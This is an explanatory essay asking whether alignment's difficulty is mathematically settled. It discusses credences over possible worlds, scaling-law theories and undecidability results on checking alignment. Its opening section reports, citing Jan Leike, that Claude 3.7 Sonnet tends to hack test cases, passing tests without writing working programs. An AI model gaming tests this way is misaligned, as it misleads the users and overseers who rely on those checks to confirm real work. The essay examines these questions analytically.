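# Alignment Difficulty as a Mathematical Fact, and the Worlds It Would Rule Out

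## What it means to say that alignment's difficulty is already settled

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what a stated target requires, whether that target is a set of instructions, the intentions behind them, or a body of values. A very capable system can still fail to do this. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases". A model with this habit, when asked for a program that passes its tests, finds a way to get past the tests without writing a program that works. Alignment difficulty is the methods, effort and time needed to build a system that is both capable and aligned. Nobody has measured it for systems much more capable than people, and researchers' guesses range from very little to more than anyone will ever have.

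People therefore state their views as credences, which are degrees of belief in a statement, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow expects rain but would not be very surprised by a dry day. In arguments about AI, people often spread their credence over "worlds", a term from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains a possible world as a maximally specific way the world could have been, with every detail filled in. A statement is necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, such as "7 is a prime number", and contingent if it is true in some and false in others, such as "life arose on Earth".

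### Easy worlds and hard worlds

An easy world is a complete description of how things might be in which alignment takes modest effort. In a hard world, the available effort is not enough to achieve alignment. There are countless worlds of each kind, differing in details such as who wins the next election, so a person who sees a 30 percent chance that "we live in an easy world" is assigning that probability to a very large set of worlds.

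A graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, shows this kind of division, with different camps spreading their probability differently across levels of difficulty. The levels include, in rising order, "trivial", building a steam engine, the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, and P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the graph to explain his own view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks alignment would be at the trivial or steam-engine level if the whole job were to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. He considers the Apollo level still very possible, is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level, and keeps substantial probability on "the hard worlds".

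Hubinger's numbers also show how such credences usually move, with evidence shifting weight from one group of worlds to another. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1 to 5 percent, because much larger models still looked like predictors rather than agents with goals of their own.

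What the graph's scale measures is less clear. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay written in reply to Hubinger, argues that even steam-engine difficulty could be fatal. Inventors of steam engines could make mistakes and try again. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, for example, built a steam vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. The builders of a superintelligent system might not get to correct a mistake like that afterwards. One reader replied that the scale shows total effort, something like person-hours, regardless of how people use them. Another took the steam-engine level to mean that methods close to today's will keep working all the way to superintelligence, in which case the worry about a single fatal try mostly disappears. The dispute matters because a problem's difficulty depends on what the builders have, including how many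 times they can fail.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on Olah's idea, sorts possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align AI. At level 1, powerful systems do the commonsense version of what people ask without any special effort to align them. Level 2 requires reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Level 6 requires tools for reading a model's internal workings, and level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the method behind all current large models. The levels are in order of difficulty, but the scale doesn't measure the gaps between them, though the essay suggests that those between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8 may be large.

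Levels 1 to 9 each name something people could do. At level 10, aligning a superintelligent system is "impossible in principle", perhaps because the very idea is incoherent. In the bleakest of the three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), safety is essentially unsolvable because it is "simply an empirical fact" that people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves. In either case the sensible plan is not to build the system, which may be why few people distinguish the two. But most empirical facts could have been otherwise, whereas an incoherent idea could not have worked in any possible world.

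### A coin, a covered coin and a digit of π

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking an audience for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will land heads. People happily answer "50–50". He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then a little grudgingly give the same answer. Before the toss, the 0.5 described chance. Now the outcome is fixed, and the 0.5 describes only the audience's ignorance. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

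(One can object that the toss was never random, since the thumb and the air fix how the coin will fall. Spiegelhalter leaves that old argument alone. The distinction survives it well enough for practical purposes: before the toss there is no face to look at, and afterwards there is.)

A credence of 0.5 also seems sensible for the claim that digit number 10<sup>100</sup> in the decimal expansion of π is odd. Five of the ten digits are odd, and no known method would let any computer that people could build calculate that one. But the definition of π fixes the digit, so a person who knows the definition has all the information needed and lacks only the computing power to use it. With a future toss or a covered coin, the person would have to wait for the toss or look under the hand. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows or could compute is usually called logical uncertainty.

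The digit differs from the covered coin in whether the wrong answer was ever possible. If the coin shows heads, a slightly harder flick would have given tails, so the audience's credence in tails went to something that could have happened. If the digit is even, no accident of history or change in the strength of gravity would have made it odd. A full description of a world in which it is odd contains a contradiction. Half of the person's credence therefore went to an impossible world, although the calculation that would expose the contradiction is far too long for anyone to carry out.

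People who argue about AI already distinguish chance from ignorance of something settled. David Matolcsi's essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) quotes Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who writes that thinking humanity has a 20 percent chance of success is different from thinking that 20 percent of the Everett branches starting from the present succeed. Everett branches are the parallel histories into which the world continually splits on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", so nearly all branches go the same way, but people do not know which way. To show how lopsided the split could be, he imagines that humanity needs 75 coincidences in a row, each with even odds. The chance of getting them all is 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>, or roughly 1 in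 40 billion trillion.

On this view the 20 percent works like a credence about the covered coin. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so extreme, and also asks why one should count from the present instead of from 200 years ago. The starting date matters if the outcome is like a covered coin, because far enough back the other outcome was still possible. Different people could have been born and different institutions could have grown. The date would make no difference if the outcome were like a digit of π, which never changes. So even if Soares is right that the outcome is fixed by now, it does not follow that the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical matter, since historical events that could have gone differently may have settled it.

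### Impossible in which sense

The word "cannot" can express different kinds of impossibility, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Nobody can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Engineers might build such a plane, but they could not change the law that limits speed. No possible world contains a married bachelor, but many philosophers hold that the laws of nature could have been different, and on their view some possible worlds allow travel faster than light.

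Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. It is logically possible, by the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Discussing alignment requires a slightly broader notion, because theorems about learning also draw on mathematics. Here, a world is logically impossible if logic and mathematics together contradict it, whatever the physical facts. Philosophers commonly hold that all mathematical truths are necessary, so a world that contradicts one is impossible even if nobody knows that it is. This view is harder to apply to the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that some philosophers suspect is neither true nor false, than to a claim about a particular digit of π, which a finite calculation would settle.

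The common assurance that alignment is "solvable in principle" can mean several different things. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes researchers for tending to assert this in a single confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. It proposes that alignment is solvable in principle if there are possible worlds where it is solved, whether or not humans can find the solution. This is a weak claim, because one such world is enough, however remote it is from ours.

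The subtitle of Leike's *Alignment is not solved* says that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He means this in a far more practical sense, referring to the models and methods that researchers have now and the work still to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him saying that a problem being solvable does not mean it is solved. The same article reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. Greenblatt considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". His claim is about effort in worlds much like this one and has little to do with whether a solution exists somewhere in the space of all possible worlds.

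Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the field's best-known pessimists, accepts the weak claim but rejects the practical one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that none of his argument concerns things that are impossible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard for success, counting any outcome with human survivors. But he denies that people are on course to find those ideas in time and get them right on "the first critical try".

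So in Yudkowsky's hard world a solution exists, and may even be short and simple, but nobody finds it soon enough. In the level-10 world there is no solution. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how someone divides credence between easy and hard worlds from their belief that alignment is solvable in principle. A proof could settle whether a method with certain properties exists, but whether people find it in time also depends on funding, politics and luck, so alignment's difficulty is partly mathematical and partly empirical.

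### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if the difficulty of alignment is like a digit of π, then some world that people assign a probability to could never have existed.

Suppose a researcher assigns a credence of 0.3 to worlds where alignment is easy and 0.7 to worlds where it is hard. If the mathematics of learning implies that a certain cheap way of training always produces an aligned system, then no possible world contains developers who use that training and end up with a misaligned system. If the researcher's hard worlds are all of that kind, the 0.7 was assigned to impossible worlds. If the mathematics shows instead that no cheap way of training can produce an aligned system, and the easy worlds are all ones where such training works, the 0.3 was assigned to impossible worlds. The hypothesis therefore favors neither optimists nor pessimists. It also doesn't require anyone to have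 found the theorem, just as a remote digit of π is already odd or even although nobody has worked out which. The difficulty could therefore be settled already while the people who argue about it remain reasonably unsure.

This does not fit well with a natural picture of inquiry described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In that picture, a person starts with many possible worlds and rules some out as evidence arrives. Seeing rain through the window, for example, rules out every world with fine weather. The picture assumes a reasoner with no cognitive limits, who would never have considered a world with a wrong digit of π possible. Real people do consider such worlds possible, and they cannot tell them from the others by inspection. The statistician Leonard Savage recognized this problem for probability theory when he considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π.

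If alignment's difficulty is already settled, we can ask which of the easy and hard worlds that people now take seriously are mathematically impossible. We can also ask what it could mean to have given an impossible world a probability of 0.3.

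## Which parts of the difficulty follow from mathematics

Training an AI model is a long calculation, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts. The architecture is a formula that turns inputs into outputs and contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A dataset supplies examples, and a task scores the model's performance on them. The weights start at values from a random number generator, and a learning rule changes them little by little to improve the score. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", the paper says. The process is hard to understand because its parts interact in complex ways.

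Let F be the function that takes an architecture, a training algorithm (the task and learning rule together), a dataset and a random seed, and returns the finished weights. The seed is a number that determines every "random" choice the computer makes. A person with unlimited paper and patience could compute F by hand, and anyone who did so without mistakes would get the same weights. The value of F at given inputs is therefore a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. Which inputs people use is a matter of history, because mathematics doesn't determine which architecture a company will choose or what people will have written on the web by the time it collects its data.

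The seed may look like a technicality, but it can matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* is a case in point: its experiment (2025) gave models further training on the same data with the same settings, using five different seeds each time. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. (The model's answers were partly random in that test too, so the seed may not explain the whole gap.)

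Much of today's training also involves people who rate answers, or software that fetches pages from the web. Such a training run still fits the scheme if the dataset includes a record of everything that came in from outside. But the inputs then include the raters' opinions, which mathematics does not determine either.

### Rounding errors

Chips keep only a limited number of digits. Because of the rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows with sums as simple as 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum into thousands of parts, and different hardware combines the parts in different orders. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which these effects changed the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights by up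 to nine percentage points across batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and GPU generations. Those measurements were of a finished model in use, but the same instability affects training. One could therefore object that a training run has no exact outcome for mathematics to determine.

Engineers have since shown that they can remove this noise. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result down to the last bit on different kinds of hardware. The project provides a tool for checking any step of its main training run on NVIDIA's GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips. *CertiSum* (2026) keeps the state of training identical across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often while running faster than ordinary 16-bit training. Large models can also have exact training runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior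 in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 as bit-for-bit deterministic from end to end.

The argument also applies to noisy runs. F is still a function, because the order in which the chips added the numbers and any hardware fault that flips a bit can count as inputs. Noise makes the inputs harder to know, but someone who doesn't know the order can still ask what share of all possible orders would lead to an aligned system, and that share is also a definite number.

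### From one run to every method

F outputs a list of numbers, none of them labelled "aligned", so a claim about alignment needs a target. To make the claim exact, suppose the target is a test, T, that every model either passes or fails. T might list every situation that can be described in up to a million characters, with the acceptable responses to each. T would then be finite, though no computer could store it. T must also require some capability, since otherwise a model that never did anything might pass.

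The simplest claim is that a training run with particular inputs yields a model that passes T. One calculation would settle it. A broader claim is that no seed would yield such a model if the other inputs stayed the same. If the seed is a 64-bit number, checking this claim would take about 18 billion billion calculations, which is impractical but doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

The claim that matters most for hard worlds is that no method within budget b yields a model that passes T. Suppose a method is a computer program that takes the available data and produces weights, and b limits the program's length and the number of steps it may run. There are fewer than 2<sup>n+1</sup> programs of at most n bits. Each either produces a passing model within the permitted steps or doesn't, so one could in principle list every program in a finite table, marked yes or no. The claim is that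 every entry is no, and this is either true or false once the target, the data and the budget are fixed.

This definition of a method is broad enough that it could include a long program that simply contains the weights of an aligned model and prints them. If the length limit allows such a program, then a method within the budget exists, but people couldn't write it without already having the model. Yudkowsky describes a similar situation with his textbook from the future. A table with no yes would therefore mean that alignment is hard for everyone, but alignment may still be hard if there is a yes, because people have to find the method.

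The time a project can spend on safety also depends on other people. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, a page from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, aims to list "basic propositions in computer science" that would make alignment difficult if true, but its grades of difficulty cover much more than computer science. Extra work on safety gives careless competitors a head start, and if dozens or hundreds of projects have the means to build a powerful system, getting all of them to behave is impossible. Arbital compares the extra work to that of making an operating system secure, which adds rather more than 5 percent to development time. A theorem might establish the least extra work that an aligned system requires, but whether a project has time for it depends on how many rivals it has and how fast they are.

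### When nobody has fixed the target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) questions whether there is any T to put into such claims. People disagree about values, and one person's values often conflict. Even if developers chose whose values should count, they would have to infer them from behaviour, which is incomplete evidence. Values also change, and AI systems may help to change them. For example, if contact with AI makes people more willing to let it act on its own, a system that fails by today's standards might pass by the standards it helped to create. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

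He also warns against choosing the target after the fact. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its action might reasonably have counted as aligned, given people's intentions and knowledge at the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, someone judging by results could call the same system misaligned. A claim of alignment is testable only if people fix the target in advance.

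Most of this is compatible with treating the target as an input. "Alignment is hard" is incomplete if it doesn't say what the system should be aligned with, just as "the station is 10 miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. Each target completes it differently, and mathematics may make some of the resulting claims true and others false. Großmann himself accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. (He doubts that anyone can guarantee more than this, partly because of limits on verifying alignment, but whether a model passes T is a different question from whether anyone can check it.)

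A moving target is harder to handle. One could make the claim definite again by replacing T with a rule that specifies which test applies after each possible history, including histories in which AI has changed people's minds. But the rule would have to describe how human values respond to AI, and nobody knows that. Großmann's objection is therefore a real problem for anyone who puts 0.7 on "hard worlds" without a target in mind, because they haven't assigned that probability to a definite claim. Two people with the same number may be thinking of different targets, and they might disagree if they named them.

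### Necessary given the inputs

Suppose a person writes a whole number on a card and a computer squares it. The person writes 12, so the computer prints 144. The square of 12 is 144 in every possible world, but the computer didn't have to print 144. It would have printed 169 if the person had written 13.

Even if the inputs to a training run guarantee that alignment is hard, it doesn't follow that alignment is necessarily hard, because the inputs could have been different. An argument for the hypothesis might overlook this: necessarily, if the inputs are these, alignment is hard; the inputs are these; therefore alignment is necessarily hard. Philosophers call this mistake a modal fallacy. In their notation, where □ means "necessarily", I stands for "the inputs are these" and H for "alignment is hard", the premises □(I → H) and I together imply H but not □H. Deriving □H this way would require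 □I, which means that no other inputs were possible.

So the hypothesis is false if it means that mathematics alone makes alignment hard, or easy, in every possible world. People could have written different books, built fewer chips or chosen another architecture, and F may give a different result for those inputs. But a world is still impossible if its outcome differs from the one F gives for its inputs.

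How much this excludes depends on which worlds people have in mind. Suppose alignment is in fact easy, but someone gives some probability to worlds where it is hard.

Some hard worlds may be impossible for any inputs. The square of a whole number never ends in 7, so a story in which the computer prints a number ending in 7 is contradictory, whatever the card says. Likewise, a general theorem about learning might rule out a certain kind of failure for every architecture, dataset and seed. Hard worlds that depend on that failure would then be impossible.

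Other hard worlds are impossible given the actual inputs. If the number on the card is 12, the result cannot end in 9, though it would if the number were 13. Such a world combines the architecture, data and budget that people actually have with a failure that only different inputs would produce. Ruling it out requires knowing the inputs as well as the mathematics, and much of that knowledge is missing for systems that nobody has designed yet.

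The remaining hard worlds are possible but not actual, like the case where the person writes 13 and the result does end in 9. Alignment is hard in such a world perhaps because the data are poorer, or because more rivals leave less time for safety work. These worlds contain no contradiction, so only evidence about the inputs can rule them out, not mathematics. Credence in them is like credence in the side of Spiegelhalter's covered coin that isn't facing up. If alignment is in fact hard, the easy worlds divide in the same way.

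### Theorems and measured laws

Ruling out a world whatever the inputs requires a theorem with very wide scope. The phrase "laws of learning" also covers regularities that researchers have only measured, though it sounds like a name for such theorems.

A standard theorem of learning theory is an example of a proved law. A learner chooses among k possible rules, one of which is correct. It sees m examples, drawn independently from some source, and picks any rule that fits them all. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most (ln k + ln(1/δ))/m. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.2 percent. The theorem is true in every possible world, but it applies only where its conditions are met. If the new examples come from a different source, it gives no bound on their error rate. Simon and colleagues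 also point out that classical guarantees like this one suit simple learning systems, while neural networks perform better than such theories can guarantee or explain.

The best-known measured laws are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss, or prediction error, to the resources used to train it. The basic form is loss = L<sub>∞</sub> + A·C<sup>−α</sup>, where C is the amount of computing, data or weights, L<sub>∞</sub> is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which gives this definition, calls the law "a local empirical model" because different experiments can produce different slopes. Researchers are also still revising the formula. According to *Skaling* (2026), the usual versions misjudge the loss when data are very scarce or very plentiful for the model's size, because they treat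 the effects of size and data as independent.

Trends over time are even more fragile. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine OpenAI's figures for 13 models measured on the same hidden sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This trend plots loss against release date, so the break doesn't refute a law relating loss to computing power. But mathematics could not have ruled out the break, as it could have if the trend were a theorem.

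A measured law could become a theorem if someone derived it. The most direct attempt so far, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), starts with two facts about text. The statistical link between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n<sup>−β</sup>. An ideal predictor's uncertainty about the next token also falls towards a floor as it is given more preceding text, and the excess above that floor shrinks as n<sup>−γ</sup>, where n is now the number of preceding tokens.

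A model trained on N tokens can detect a link only if the link is stronger than the sampling noise, which is about N<sup>−1/2</sup>. Setting n<sup>−β</sup> equal to N<sup>−1/2</sup> gives the furthest distance at which the model can learn anything useful, n = N<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. With this distance, the formula for uncertainty gives an excess loss that shrinks as N<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>, so the exponent of the scaling law is γ/(2β). Both γ and β are measured from the text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should then cut the excess loss by about a third. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with results from models that the team trained from scratch.

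The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the text within its useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and some older methods. They tested distances only up to a few tens of tokens, while leading models process more than 100,000 at a time. The values of γ and β are also contingent, because people could have written differently. Even a rigorous version would therefore have the form "necessarily, if the text and the network have certain properties, the loss falls in a certain way".

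*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers a rival theory, in which the exponents come from general features of the networks and depend much less on the data. One such feature is softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. It would make one part of the loss inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, so that halving this part takes eight times as long. Two other parts would be inversely proportional to the network's width and depth. The data would affect only the coefficients of these terms, so a world with quite different literature would have the same exponents. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis. In its favour, earlier estimates of the data exponent for the Chinchilla models were 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one third. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also finds scores growing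 at about the predicted rate in some attention heads, the parts of a language model that select relevant earlier text, but not in the final component, which predicts the next token.

One third is far from 0.185, but both theories may be right, each about a different situation. The first describes models that have ample computing power but run short of text. The second describes models that mostly see each text once and are limited by the number of training steps.

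Neither theory fits easily with the experiments of Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They trained small networks on random walks through random graphs, which contain no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law. That counts against the idea that scaling laws must be inherited from the data, which Liu and colleagues had already challenged in 2025 with a different mechanism. They also trained networks on progressively simpler versions of language, and the exponent for model size changed steadily, which fits poorly with a theory of fixed exponents.

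The same experiments show that a theorem about one method may be of little use for predicting how another behaves. Learning the random walks just by counting how often each step occurs provably gives an excess loss almost exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, which is an exponent of 1. The networks' measured exponent was about 0.75.

Complete derivations exist for toy models. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive the scaling laws for a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) attempts a single derivation for model size, data and computing power, and notes that researchers still often treat the laws as "observational constants". Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that "we still do not know" why the loss of real models follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

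These results all concern loss, but a model can predict text very well and still fail T. So even a proved scaling law would not rule out any hard worlds without another theorem connecting loss to alignment.

### Four cases

An example shows what a theorem of the right kind would do. Data are sufficient if an ideal reader could work out from them the behaviour people intend. Let L be the statement that the learning rule recovers the intended behaviour whenever the data are sufficient, and let D be the statement that the available data are sufficient. Suppose alignment is easy if both are true and hard otherwise.

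L is a mathematical statement, so it is true in all possible worlds or in none. D is empirical, because it depends on what data people manage to collect. A researcher who can't prove or refute L gives it a credence of 0.6. She gives D a credence of 0.5 and regards the two as independent, so she multiplies to get her credence in each combination.

| Case | Alignment | Credence now | Credence after a proof of L |
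|---|---|---|---|
| L true, D true | easy | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| L true, D false | hard | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| L false, D true | hard | 0.2 | 0 |
| L false, D false | hard | 0.2 | 0 |

Her credence that alignment is hard is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. If someone proves L, the two cases in which L is false disappear. The remaining two had 0.3 each, so she divides both by 0.6 to make them add up to 1, and her credence in "hard" falls to 0.5. It doesn't fall further because the proof isn't evidence about the data. A refutation of L would remove the two cases in which L is true, including the only easy one, and her credence in "hard" would rise to 1.

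She could also learn that D is true by examining the data. That would remove the second and fourth cases and leave two with credences of 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, so her credence in "hard" would be 0.4. The arithmetic is the same as for the proof, but if L is true, the second case was a real possibility, because people could have collected worse data. A proof of L removes two cases with a total credence of 0.4, and no choice of data could have made either of them true.

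## What impossibility theorems about alignment exclude

A proof of L would remove hard worlds, while most of the impossibility theorems that researchers have applied to alignment would remove easy ones. Nearly all of these theorems are about checking whether a system is aligned. Checking also matters for building an aligned system, because developers who can't check a system may have to release it without knowing what it will do. But a theorem about checking can seem to exclude far more than it does, so its exact wording is important.

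### Rice's theorem

The best known of these results is H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem about computer programs. For each input, a program either produces an output or runs forever, and this mapping is the function it computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as a set P of computable functions. A program is aligned if the function it computes belongs to P. The property is non-trivial if at least one computable function belongs to P and at least one doesn't. By Rice's theorem, if P is non-trivial, no program can take the code of any given program and always report correctly whether that program is aligned.

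The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program M and every input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. Suppose a universal alignment checker existed. A program that runs forever without answering counts as misaligned, because the target requires some capability. Let Q be any aligned program. For any M and w, we can write a program N that responds to every question by first running M on w, ignoring the result, and then answering as Q would.

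If M stops on w, N gives the same answers as Q, so N is aligned. If M never stops, N never gets as far as the question, so N is misaligned. Running the checker on N's code would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. This would work for every M and w, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no such checker. (If silence counts as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned program in place of Q.)

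The theorem excludes every world in which a regulator has software that gives the right verdict on every program. It excludes a machine with this ability only if no machine can compute more than a program can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that present-day physics supports this assumption, called the physical Church–Turing thesis, but it isn't a theorem. Such a machine might exist under other laws of nature.

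Rice's theorem also covers only what a program does, not how it does it. Fox's example of a property it doesn't cover is the number of states in a machine's design, which anyone can count. If alignment depends partly on how a system reaches its answers, for instance on whether it considers deceiving people, the theorem doesn't apply directly. Fox uses this point against Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the problem of controlling a superintelligence is unsolvable because a solution would also solve the halting problem. The objection is correct but may not help much. "Is aligned and has an even number of states" depends partly on the design, yet the proof above still works for it, because one can always add an unused state to N.

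### Three claims that sound alike

Let C stand for checkers and S for systems. R(C, S) means that C gives the right verdict on S, and A(S) means that S is aligned.

| Claim | In symbols | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No checker is right about every system | ¬∃C ∀S R(C, S) | Follows from Rice's theorem |
| Some system defeats every checker | ∃S ∀C ¬R(C, S) | False |
| No aligned system exists | ¬∃S A(S) | Contradicts a condition of the theorem |

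For any given system, at least one possible checker gives the right answer. If one program prints "aligned" whatever code it receives and another always prints "misaligned", one of them must be right about that system. Neither is useful, though, because nobody knows which one is right.

People who call a system uncheckable usually mean that nobody can prove what it will do. Rice's theorem implies a limit of this kind, because any set of axioms from which nothing false follows must leave the alignment of some program undecided. If the axioms settled every case, a mathematician could go through all possible proofs in order until she found the one she needed, and this procedure would be a universal checker, which the theorem rules out. Gumbau Mezquita derives a similar gap from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But which program is undecided depends on the axioms, and stronger axioms may settle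 it. Developers also don't need to build such a program. Fox makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which rules out a single procedure that can judge every function but leaves open whether somebody can judge a particular one.

The theorem also cannot show that there are no aligned systems, because it applies only if some program computes a function in P. If no program did, a checker could always correctly answer no. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI system, but still concludes that people could build systems with guarantees from the ground up.

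### Finite machines

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that the theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, because they read a limited amount of text and store numbers to a limited number of digits. A checker could in principle try every possible input to such a model, as with the finite test T. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for any one fixed system, but he compares the task to solving chess. A finite procedure would find the right move in each of the about 10<sup>44</sup> chess positions, but no computer could ever complete it.

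A system that rewrites itself may pass through many configurations, so Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers every finite one. He uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order logic, a standard language for describing objects and the relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses halting. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of M ending in a stop. Some finite structure fits this description if M stops, and none does if M runs forever. A program that could decide all such statements would therefore solve the halting problem.

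However, the structures in this theorem can be of any size. Any computer people could build has a maximum size, and there are finitely many structures up to that size. The theorem also covers every possible statement, but many particular statements are easy to prove for all finite structures at once.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking a single finite system against the worst specifications in a rich logical language can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory (memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). He infers that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some of these specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial running times, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, a procedure that takes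 n<sup>log₂ n</sup> steps isn't polynomial, but for n = 1,000 it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, compared with about 10<sup>301</sup> for one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether its safety will survive its next change to itself. (The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status.) He also makes the stronger claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow, because a particular system can be proven safe even if no algorithm works for all systems. Suppose a program answers every question with a 0 followed by its version number, and changes itself only by raising that number by one. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version's answers begin with 0, so if safety means beginning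 with 0, the program has a lasting certificate.

### Neural networks and transformers

Großmann's argument that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use relies partly on a list of results about how hard checking is. Several of them concern the kinds of networks people actually build.

*Reluplex* (2017) gives one such result for networks with ReLUs, units found in many neural networks that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Deciding whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain limits, such as an unsafe one, is NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP. Establishing that no unsafe input exists is coNP-complete, and it is just as hard because it settles the same question.

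Each unit can be either on or off. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve easily. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is too many to check one by one.

The team behind the result nevertheless verified properties of 45 networks of this size, with 300 ReLUs each, intended for use aboard aircraft. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes their algorithm, which first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring whether each unit is on or off. This often yields limits on the numbers that leave a unit just one possible state, so far fewer combinations remain. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) likewise describes the slow splitting into cases as unnecessary in many instances. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm of this kind must fail on some networks,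 but evidently people can build useful networks that are feasible to verify.

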